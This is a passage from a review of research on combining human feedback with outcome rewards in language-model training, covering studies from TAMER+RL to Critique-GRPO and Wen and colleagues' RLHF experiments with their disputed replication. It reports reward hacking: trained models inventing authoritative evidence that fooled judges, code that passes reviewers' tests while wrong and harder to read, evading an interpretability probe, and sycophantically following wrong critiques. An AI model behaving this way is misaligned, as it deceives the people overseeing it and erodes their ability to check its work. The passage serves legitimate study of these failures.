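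One user gave 115 marks, the most of the four, but an agent trained only on those marks lost by 96. With practice, it won by 93. At one point, adding more of this user's marks made the agent worse if it hadn't practised (from −86 to −130), but better if it had practised for 100 battles (from −9 to 77). Judah and colleagues suspect that some of the marks were noisy. This is fairly direct evidence for the supporting view, because the reward let the agent benefit from marks that were harmful by themselves.

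The live study had the opposite result. Each user taught a critique-only agent for 30 minutes and a combined agent for 60, to allow for practice time. Nine of the ten users got the critique-only agent to a score of 50, and six got it to 80. For the combined agent, the numbers were six and four.

Most users gave the critique-only agent nearly twice as much advice as the combined agent. With the combined agent, they waited three to seven minutes for each practice session, and some then got a poor policy that seemed to ignore their advice. Judah and colleagues think this frustration probably lowered the quality of the critiques, though they only counted the critiques and did not measure their accuracy. If they are right, adding a reward made the feedback less informative without any gaming by the agent. The waiting may have caused much of the problem, and the researchers suggest letting users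 leave during practice and check in occasionally.

### Late and missing feedback

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) applies the same general idea to neural networks. One network estimates future reward from the environment, and another predicts human feedback. The agent adds their outputs only when it chooses an action, and the weight on the predicted feedback shrinks at every step.

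In most of the experiments, a program simulated the human. In a maze, it gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, and 70% of the feedback arrived one or two steps late. Adding the feedback directly to the reward sped up learning when there was no delay, but with delays the agent did about as well as one with no feedback. The two-network agent handled the delays better. When the feedback stopped after 30 episodes, an agent that relied on feedback alone stopped improving, while the combined agent kept improving from the reward.

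Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a maze from a real person's facial expressions. The car learned well even though the classifier confused good and bad reactions about 15% of the time. In these cases the reward makes up for feedback that is late, absent or misread, which is a different problem from a fooled reviewer giving clear but wrong feedback. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) includes both TAMER+RL and DQN-TAMER and notes that researchers had yet to explore effective ways of combining the two kinds of reward.

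### Right answers and right reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models, run at DeepMind. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, which a computer can check. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step, which checking the answer can't catch.

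| Training | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reward for correct final answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model also trained on human step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

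(The first three systems chose among 96 solutions by majority vote, and the last two used their reward model to choose.)

Rewarding final answers in addition to training on human-written solutions lowered answer errors by about two points and left reasoning errors roughly unchanged. This fits the view that people supply the reasoning and the reward corrects the results. But human-written solutions aren't feedback on the model's own work. Only the last system used such feedback. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions from the model, and the researchers used these labels to adjust a reward model already trained on final answers. The adjusted reward model did no better than the one without the labels.

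This may be partly because the labels were redundant. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the final-answer labels they had learned from. They found this surprising and cautioned that it may be specific to the dataset. Wrong steps may rarely lead to right answers on grade-school problems, so the answer would be a good indicator of whether the reasoning was correct.

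The annotators' disagreements are weak evidence about how informative their feedback is. For the model trained only on final answers, both annotators found an error in 7.9% of the solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed on 24%. They disagreed on 13% for the imitation-trained model, and 15% once it had also trained on final answers. Adding the reward to human guidance therefore didn't noticeably make the solutions harder to judge, but training on the reward without that guidance may have made them harder. The difference between 13% and 15% means little with 200 solutions per model, and the model trained only on final answers also made more mistakes, which gave the annotators more to disagree about.

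### Letting the checker set the range

More recent work on language models combines a checker with a reward model during training. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a paper from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, started by comparing the two on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a lenient threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. About half of the answers were correct, so the checker's verdict provides roughly 0.47 bits about correctness and the reward model's verdict about 0.19. (The reward model's full score contains more than its verdict.)

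Tao and colleagues report that simply blending the two signals tends to destabilize training. Their method, HERO, first divides the answers to a problem into those that pass the check and those that fail. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each group:

failing answers: from −α to +α

passing answers: from 1 − β to 1 + β

With α and β both at 0.05, a failing answer scores at most 0.05 and a passing answer at least 0.95. So the reward model can rank answers within the passing group or the failing group, but it can't put a failing answer above a passing one. When all answers to a problem pass or all fail, the reward model alone determines which answers training reinforces. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely.

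The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems at a time and compared HERO with each of its two signals alone. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
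| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO scored higher than the better of the two baselines in every comparison, by 1.7 to 9.2 points. On a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, the margin was 2.0 to 5.6 points. This is strong evidence that, at least in mathematics, combining a checker with a learned score can work better than using either alone.

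HERO is much weaker evidence about human feedback. Tao and colleagues note that most reward models for mathematics learn from problems with checkable answers, so both of HERO's signals are mainly about correctness. The checker's signal is strict and coarse and the reward model's is lenient and fine-grained, but people aren't judging anything that the checker can't measure.

HERO would also score the visible shortcut above honest work in the table at the start of this section. If a program has to pass every test to count as correct, honest work that passes half of them scores at most 0.05, while the shortcut scores at least 0.95, however much the reviewers dislike it. With a plain sum, strong disapproval can outweigh a passed test. HERO prevents this by design, which makes sense only if developers trust the checker more than the reviewers.

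### Better scores and better information

A policy trained on both human feedback and an added reward can improve even if the feedback has become uninformative, because the reward may account for all of the improvement. One of HERO's tests replaced the reward model with one about ten times as large. The score rose from 62.0 to 62.8 on problems that are easy to check and fell from 73.2 to 71.4 on one set that is hard to check. If the larger model is a better judge, the results hardly reflect its extra information.

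Knox and Stone, Arakawa and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues measured how well the trained system performed. Judah and colleagues counted critiques, and Uesato and colleagues had people look for errors. None of them compared how accurately the same people judged a system trained with the added reward and one trained without it.

The revised table also shows why task success can't replace that comparison. If training on the sum runs to completion, every output is honest work with a feedback score of 0.8. The scores are then as uninformative as in the original table, where only unnoticed shortcuts remain. Test results would mislead a developer trying to tell the two cases apart, because the shortcuts pass every test while the honest work passes only half.

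## The view that it depends on how the feedback enters training

In the tables in the last two sections, a review is a score that training adds to a test result. On the third view, much of the trouble comes from turning the review into a score. The same comment may help a model that reads it, or one that learns from a corrected program, but do harm when it is converted into a reward score. If so, how developers use the comment matters more than whether they also reward test results.

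### Ratings depend on what the learner did before

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward function, so the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback this way. Paid online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. They rated every step from −50 to 50 on a slider that ran from punishments to praise and treats.

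The dog actually followed a script. For the first two rounds, it walked straight through the green cells, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step. The median rating was 24 from people whose dog had walked through the green cells, −23.5 from those whose dog had always taken the detour, and −18 from those whose dog had taken the best route. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, but it can't easily explain why one group praised the same step that the others punished.

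MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback is better read as an advantage, here meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total expected if the learner behaves as it currently does. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of +5 when the learner nearly always takes the worst route, and −5 when it nearly always takes the best one. The best route's advantage falls from +10 to about 0 as the learner improves, so praise for that route fades even though it is still worth 10.

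This makes ratings less informative for anyone who ignores when people gave them. A rating of 0 could mean an excellent action from an excellent learner or a poor action from a poor one. A reward model trained on ratings from both stages would get contradictory labels for the middle route, even though no judge made a mistake and no policy gamed the ratings. An outcome reward that speeds up learning would presumably make the ratings shift faster, but the experiment didn't test this. The problem is smaller when people rate a whole GRPO group at once, because subtracting the group mean removes the baseline the ratings share. Side-by-side rankings, like those used for InstructGPT, should also avoid much of the problem.

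The paper's own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each piece of feedback directly as an advantage:

update = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

With COACH, when praise fades to zero, the update is zero and the learner keeps the habit. TAMER, the button-based method that TAMER+RL extends, instead treats feedback as an estimate of an action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two on a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, they gave the robot many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving forward. With COACH,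 any positive feedback for staying still makes that action more likely.

Praise made the behaviour worse in this case only because of how the algorithm interpreted it. In the robot study, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. However, one of the researchers did the training and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so the study is more a demonstration of COACH than a fair comparison. The dog experiment is better evidence of how ordinary people give feedback.

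### One critique, three routes

A reviewer might write "the loop skips the last item" about a thirty-line program. Developers can convert this critique into a numerical reward, give it to the model as input, or use it to produce a corrected program for the model to imitate.

When the feedback enters training as a reward, the sentence becomes a score, say 0.4. As with the remark about the empty e-mail field, the score doesn't show what is wrong, so training treats the faulty line and the good ones alike. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, object to this loss of information and propose training on the text instead.

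With the text route, the model gets the task, its program and the sentence, and writes a new version. This can repair the program immediately, but the model's weights stay the same, so it may make the same mistake tomorrow. Luo and colleagues make the effect last by training on feedback as text. They put each piece of feedback in front of the task and train the model to produce the output that received it. The model thereby learns which programs tend to get "the loop skips the last item" and which get "correct and efficient". Afterwards, a user puts the desired feedback in front of a new task. If training works perfectly, the result is

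P(output | task, feedback) ∝ P(output | task) × P(feedback | task, output)

For example, suppose the original model writes the faulty loop 70% of the time and a correct one 30% of the time. Reviewers write "handles every item" for 10% of the faulty programs and 80% of the correct ones. Given that feedback as a prompt, the model should write the correct loop about 77% of the time (0.24 out of 0.31).

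In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat GRPO with numerical rewards. Luo and colleagues also say that it avoids the risk of reward hacking, but their derivation casts doubt on this. They show that conditioning on favourable feedback is equivalent to maximizing the log-probability of getting that feedback, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If reviewers praise work that uses an unnoticed shortcut as often as honest work, conditioning on praise does not favour honest work over the shortcut. Written feedback preserves more of what reviewers noticed than a number does, but they can't describe a shortcut they missed.

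In the third route, someone or the model itself fixes the loop, and the model then trains to imitate the corrected program. It gets a working version of the faulty line, but nothing marks that line as the one that changed. It also learns to imitate everything else in the program, such as a misleading variable name that the reviewer didn't mention.

| Route | What training uses | What it keeps | What it discards |
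|---|---|---|---|
| Reward number | 0.4 | How the program compares with others | Where the fault is and what kind it is |
| Text | "The loop skips the last item" | The location and nature of the fault | Nothing in the sentence, but it contains no ranking |
| Correction | A program with a working loop | The repair | The reason for the repair |

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, describes a similar range, from training on full critiques to compressing a judgement into a single number. According to the survey, early work on corrections trained models only on the revised output, while later work also kept the critique so that the model could learn how the two are connected.

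### Critique-GRPO

Developers can also combine the routes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, use critiques to get corrected answers and a numerical reward to decide which answers to reinforce. They added critiques because reinforcement learning with rewards alone left some maths problems unsolved. Their best version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small open model, trained this way still failed all four attempts on about 29% of its training questions.

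The researchers gave the model three types of critique on these failures and asked it to try again. An indicative critique only states that the solution is incorrect. The second type adds the correct final answer. The third, a chain-of-thought critique, goes through the solution step by step, looks for errors and ends with a verdict. The first two types led to a correct answer on about 7% of the questions, and step-by-step critiques on 55%. So the correct answer added nothing to the bare verdict here, whereas an explanation of the mistake helped a great deal. (Some of the 7% may be luck, since the model got another attempt.)

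Their training method, Critique-GRPO, has three steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a question. Each gets a critique and a reward, 1 if correct and 0 if not. For the two simpler critique types, a rule compares the final answer with the known one. For step-by-step critiques, the reward comes from the critique's own verdict.
2. If every answer failed, the policy reads the question, each answer and its critique, and writes refined answers. These get rewards too. The method keeps a few of them and prefers correct ones.
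3. Training uses the original and refined answers together. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean of the combined group, without division by the standard deviation.

Suppose four answers to a question all fail, so the policy would learn nothing from them alone. If the method adds one correct refined answer, the mean reward becomes 0.2, which gives the refined answer an advantage of +0.8 and each of the others −0.2. The update trains the policy to give the refined answer to the original question, without the critique in the prompt. It also gives extra weight to words in the refined answer to which the policy currently assigns low probability. The critique therefore affects training only through the answer it helped to produce.

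Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason this should help. If a solution has five steps with ten options each, a learner told only whether the whole solution is right may have to search through 100,000 combinations. With a critique that identifies the first wrong step each time, it needs on the order of 50 attempts, and if the critique also supplies the right step, about five. Language models don't guess at random, and critiques can be wrong, so the real reduction will be smaller.

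The main results are average percentages of correct answers on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation of correct refined answers | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Reward only (better of two methods) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, bare verdict | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, verdict and correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
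| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

In the abstract, the Qwen models' improvement of 15.0 to 21.6 points is measured against models without this training. Compared with reward-only training, the improvement was 4.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other.

Nearly half of that smaller gain came without an informative critique. Adding a bare verdict, which contains the same information as a reward of 0, improved the two models by 2.0 and 1.6 points. Step-by-step critiques added another 2.5 and 2.2. Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Introducing critiques and a randomly chosen refined answer added 0.6 points, choosing better refined answers added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. The extra weighting requires refined answers, so the 0.6 understates what critiques contribute. Still, much of the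 benefit depends on how strongly training uses the corrections.

Timing also mattered. A model trained first on rewards alone, and then to imitate corrections of its remaining failures, averaged 43.2%, compared with 47.1% for the combined method. This is fairly good evidence that critiques and outcome rewards can work together. But all the critiques came from rules or language models, so the result isn't evidence about what people would write.

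### Critiques of a whole group

Critique-GRPO refines each failed answer separately. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead show the model all the failed answers to a prompt together with their critiques. A refined version can then combine the good parts of different answers. For example, one program might skip the last item but handle empty lists correctly, while another does the opposite. If the original group of answers did badly, their method, GOLF, replaces one failed answer with a successful refined one. It also trains the model to refine better.

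On Qwen3-8B, GOLF averaged 69.3 on tests of chat, instruction following and creative writing, compared with 67.0 for the same kind of reward without critiques. Critique-GRPO also scored 67.0, so individual critiques did not raise this model's average on these open-ended tasks. GOLF's lead over Critique-GRPO was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 50.2 to 40.9. But nearly half of that lead comes from one length-adjusted win rate, and the improvement given for it in the paper's text is much smaller than the one in its results table. The gains on competition maths were more modest. For example, Qwen3-8B solved 58.5% of the 2024 AIME problems with GOLF, 55.5% with Critique-GRPO and 55.1% with rewards alone.

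When Huang and colleagues removed the critiques and left only the failed answers, average performance fell by 18.9% on open-ended tasks and 4.9% on maths. So the content of the critiques mattered, especially where no rule could check the answer. They also found that including refined answers in reinforcement learning gave scores 37.1% higher on average than imitating the same answers. This is direct evidence that how feedback enters training matters, at least for corrections.

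Rewards alone can also affect how well a model uses written feedback. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct checklists for improving its answers. Reward-only training raised the share of answers that met every item from 31.8% to 42.8% overall, but lowered it from 49.3% to 45.1% in law. With GOLF, the overall share was 57.1%. Language models supplied the critiques and scores for the open-ended tasks, and another language model judged the final results, so some of the gains on those tasks may reflect biases that these models share.

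### One signal as a reward and as text

None of these studies keeps the content of the feedback the same and changes only whether it enters training as a reward or in some other way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, comes closer, but it uses the accuracy of a model's predictions about what it will see next instead of human feedback.

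Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulator. At each step the model predicted features such as its next location, and a program checked the prediction. The reward version added a reward equal to 0.1 times the change in this accuracy from one step to the next. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, while completing the task earns 10. Even so, the 4-billion-parameter model completed only 0.7% of tasks after training with them, compared with 42.9% for the matching run without them.

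The cause was group normalization. When every attempt in a group fails, the total reward for attempt i is

R(i) = C + λ·s(i) − p(i)

Here C is the task reward that all attempts share, λ is the weight on the prediction term s, and p is a penalty for invalid actions. Wang's proposition concerns groups in which differences in the prediction term are much larger than differences in the penalty and than the small constant in the denominator. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives

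advantage(i) ≈ (s(i) − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

The weight λ has disappeared, just as the weight on the reviewers' scores did when all programs passed their tests. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in every run the largest advantages were between about 7 and 9 and the final success rate was 1% or less. Advantages can get this large because the normalization pools up to about 200 steps. The policy learned to stay in predictable situations, so it failed more often, and these failures created more groups where only predictions mattered. Eventually it predicted perfectly but completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprises wouldn't just sit in a dark room.

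Removing the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The model then completed 52.9% of tasks with the prediction reward, close to the 57.9% it completed with the same normalization and no prediction reward. So the signal can be harmless as a reward, although it didn't help.

Wang also used the signal as text, training the model to reproduce correct predictions alongside its normal reinforcement learning. This method is closest to the correction route. Success rates in three runs were 52% to 69%, compared with 41% to 49% without the extra training. However, training on shuffled predictions gave 68% and 81%, and training on random vocabulary gave 87%, so the benefit evidently didn't come from the information in the text. At 8 billion parameters, training on correct predictions at full weight made two of three runs collapse to zero success, so the text route isn't reliably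 safe either.

These results support the claim that how a signal enters training can determine whether it does harm, but not the claim that text works better because it contains more information. Most configurations had only one run, and all the main comparisons used one family of models. The algebra applies to any reward term, including a human rating with a tiny weight. Whether the rating would also ruin the policy depends partly on how easily the policy can raise it without doing the task. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of similar spread, which the policy couldn't control, performance fell to 23.4% but didn't collapse.

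### When the critique is wrong

A model that learns from the wording of critiques may also follow bad ones. Suppose the reviewer misreads the program and says the loop skips something when it doesn't. If the review becomes a reward number, the mistake lowers one program's score and other reviews may outweigh it, but the written critique is a specific instruction to change a working loop. In their survey, Tayal and colleagues report that methods that keep the full critique preserve the richest signal, but that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, even incorrect ones. They cite earlier work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, and give no measurements of their own. They also note that the field lacks formal guarantees about when written feedback improves learning.

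Experiments on conversations suggest the concern is realistic. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student mentioned an answer while asking a model for help. Mentioning the correct answer raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning a wrong one lowered it by up to 15. The effects were generally much smaller for the full-size models. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accept a user's objection more often when it includes reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong. The explanations that make good critiques useful may therefore also make bad critiques more harmful. But these experiments tested how models respond to feedback during a conversation, not what they learn from training on it.

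An outcome reward can limit the damage. If the model "repairs" the working loop so that it runs one step too far, the program fails its tests and gets a reward of 0, and training makes the model less likely to write it again. This only works if the check is independent of the critique, like the rules that Critique-GRPO uses with its simpler critique types. In the step-by-step version, a critic that makes a mistake may also approve an answer that follows its bad advice.

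Even an independent check can filter out good critiques. Critique-GRPO has the model refine its answers only when every original answer fails. Since the customer-list function passes its tests, the model would never receive the reviewer's correct remark about the empty e-mail field. If the developers asked for a refined version anyway, it would get the same reward as the faulty one, so training wouldn't favour it. The remark could have an effect only if the developers added a test for empty fields or trained on the correction without requiring it to score higher on the tests.

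## Do human judges become less accurate after reward training?

The experiments in the last three sections mostly measured how well a trained model performed. To test the feedback itself, researchers must have people judge outputs from before and after training, without knowing which is which, and compare their judgments with known answers. Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, with about 150 hours of human judging.

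### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

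For each task, the researchers first trained a small open model to imitate good examples, then used PPO to raise a reward. They tried three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward model (question answering).** It imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about similar passages.
- **General reward model (question answering).** It learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts.
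- **Two simple tests (programming).** A program got 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward is a weak outcome reward because it ignores about 32 of the 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose it to imitate human checking. In a pilot study, their evaluators judged programs mainly by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The reward's two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness and almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

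The question-answering judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programming judges were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers first held a practice round for all the judges and removed people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. The remaining judges earned more for correct verdicts, and none saw the same question twice.

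### Higher approval, more mistakes

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong more than half the time. In the opening section's calculation, a rise in false positives about as large as the one for programming cut the information in a verdict by more than half.

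Uneven improvement is an unlikely explanation, because fixing the obvious mistakes should have made more outputs correct. The programming model seems to have learned to avoid the faults that simple tests expose without producing many more correct programs.

Judges put in at least as much effort after the model's reward training as before. On questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The rise in errors was also spread across most judges. In question answering, the error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one (p = 0.003 for both). In programming, it rose for nine judges out of ten, but the p-value of 0.049 only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the statistical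 evidence is weaker than for question answering.

### How the judges went wrong

In question answering, the model often invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and an argument might switch from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence looked authoritative. In one case, the model made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. Judges also approved more of the wrong answers with full confidence.

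In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated control flow. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's version had a clear structure, and the judge could easily find the fault by reading it. The trained model's version had tangled, nested loops and conditions, so the judge had to rely on tests instead. That version passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's version.

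The judges could normally find faults by reading the code or testing it. Training on the simple tests made testing less useful, because the judges' own tests were of the same kind. The code also became less readable, which made it harder to find faults by reading instead.

An automatic detector might not help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the reward-trained models.

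Despite the large effects, this experiment doesn't test what happens when developers add an outcome reward to human feedback. The question-answering models trained only on rewards learned from human judgements, so their judges became less accurate without any added reward. The programming model trained only on an outcome reward.

### What a better outcome reward did

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more directly relevant to the dispute. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, which the model received for correct answers in question answering and for passing every APPS test in programming. Judges then evaluated outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

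This time correctness rose. Human approval increased only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate went up far less than under the original rewards. In programming, the judges became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

The programming comparison is the best evidence from human judges that outcome rewards support feedback. Both versions trained only on test results, but one used two easy tests and the other used all of them. The weak reward made human judgement much worse, while the thorough one did little harm and improved the judges' calibration. This fits the tables in the earlier sections, where the effect of an outcome reward depends on whether it reinforces the faults that people miss. However, the thorough reward had no gaps to exploit because it was also the researchers' definition of correctness, and few developers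 have a test suite like that. The comparison also used only ten judges.

In question answering, the model learned to choose the right answer more often, but its explanations were generally unconvincing and left many judges unsure. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not encourage good explanations. An "unsure" verdict counted as not approving, so a judge could be marked wrong when a correct answer came with a poor argument.

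### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training set-up. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF produces the effect. Carroll also co-authored the study with the ticket-booking chatbot.

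Researchers who had planned to build on the work of Wen and colleagues reran the question-answering training with the original code. As in the paper, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

The code turned out to cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length before showing them to the model. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. In about 86–88% of cases, it didn't. (With the full story, GPT-4o chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so it was reasonably qualified to make this check.)

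The reward models received even less information: the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. The model being trained usually couldn't determine the answer, and the reward model scoring it couldn't check that answer, so the main way to raise its reward was to make its argument sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained the model with the general reward model, giving both it and the reward model the full story. They used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in such long texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and revised the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

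A control run kept the new policy and instructions but again left out parts of the stories. Accuracy was barely above chance, so the full stories explain most of the gain. However, accuracy did not fall during this run, although it had fallen in the original experiment, so the change of policy or instructions was enough to stop the decline. The control run therefore doesn't support the post's summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information. The control also defined reward hacking narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls. If accuracy stayed near chance while a model's arguments became more persuasive, the model would not meet this definition, but it could still mislead people.

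The replication has other limits. Chandna and colleagues reran the training in only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so although the repaired model was right much more often, it is not known whether people could recognize the 28% of its answers that were still wrong.

They found milder problems in the programming task. The set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, but in the version posted on LessWrong in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect. The critique therefore casts less doubt on the programming result, though that result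 is based on the fewest judges.

### The original authors' reply

The original authors defended the set-up in discussions with the critics, who published the defense in the LessWrong version. They say the weak reward models are an intrinsic part of the design, meant to simulate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also say they never prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do it.

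The point about time is partly convincing. A passage of 5,000 tokens is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the judges had only three minutes. But real reviewers often approve work without reading everything relevant to it.

A hurried reader can still look up a suspicious quotation, but the reward model had no story to check. The task-specific reward model also learned from the judgements of people who had a tool that marked quotations not found in the story. Training removed this check on quotations, and invented evidence was one of the main ways the trained model misled its judges. The paper describes its pipeline as standard and does not mention the shortened stories, so its readers could not take them into account.

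The critique does not invalidate the judges' measured error rates. The judges had the passages and still approved more of these models' wrong answers. But it is unclear how often normal training produces such models. The question-answering result is best read as evidence about training on a reward that can't measure correctness, and is only weak evidence about RLHF in general.

The missing text may also have affected the oracle-reward runs in question answering. If those models saw the same shortened stories, they often lacked the facts needed for a good explanation, and better rewards could not have supplied those facts.

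### Correct answers that people can't check

Even when the reward measures correctness exactly, training on it can make a model's work harder to judge. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. They call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can understand it well enough to spot any errors.

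Researchers first trained a model only on whether its final answer was correct. It became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They could reliably judge solutions from before training, but they were slower and noticeably less accurate on the trained model's solutions, especially for problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where developers would most need human judgement.

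This seems to conflict with the appendix result that thorough tests made programming judges better calibrated, probably partly because the rewards covered different amounts of the work. A full test suite runs the whole program, and the judges could run it too. An answer check covers only the last line of a maths solution, while the contractors had to judge all of it. The reward did not discourage repetition or gibberish in the rest. The time limits also differed greatly. With 45 seconds per solution, greater length alone would make judging harder, and people might regain some of the lost accuracy if they had several minutes.

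### Rewarding work that can be checked

Kirchner and colleagues then added a second model to the training, a verifier that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. In the main results, the verifier is much smaller than the prover, the model that writes the solutions. In one example, it had a thousandth of the prover's computing power. The prover earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct when the prover is prompted to be helpful and wrong when it is prompted to be sneaky.

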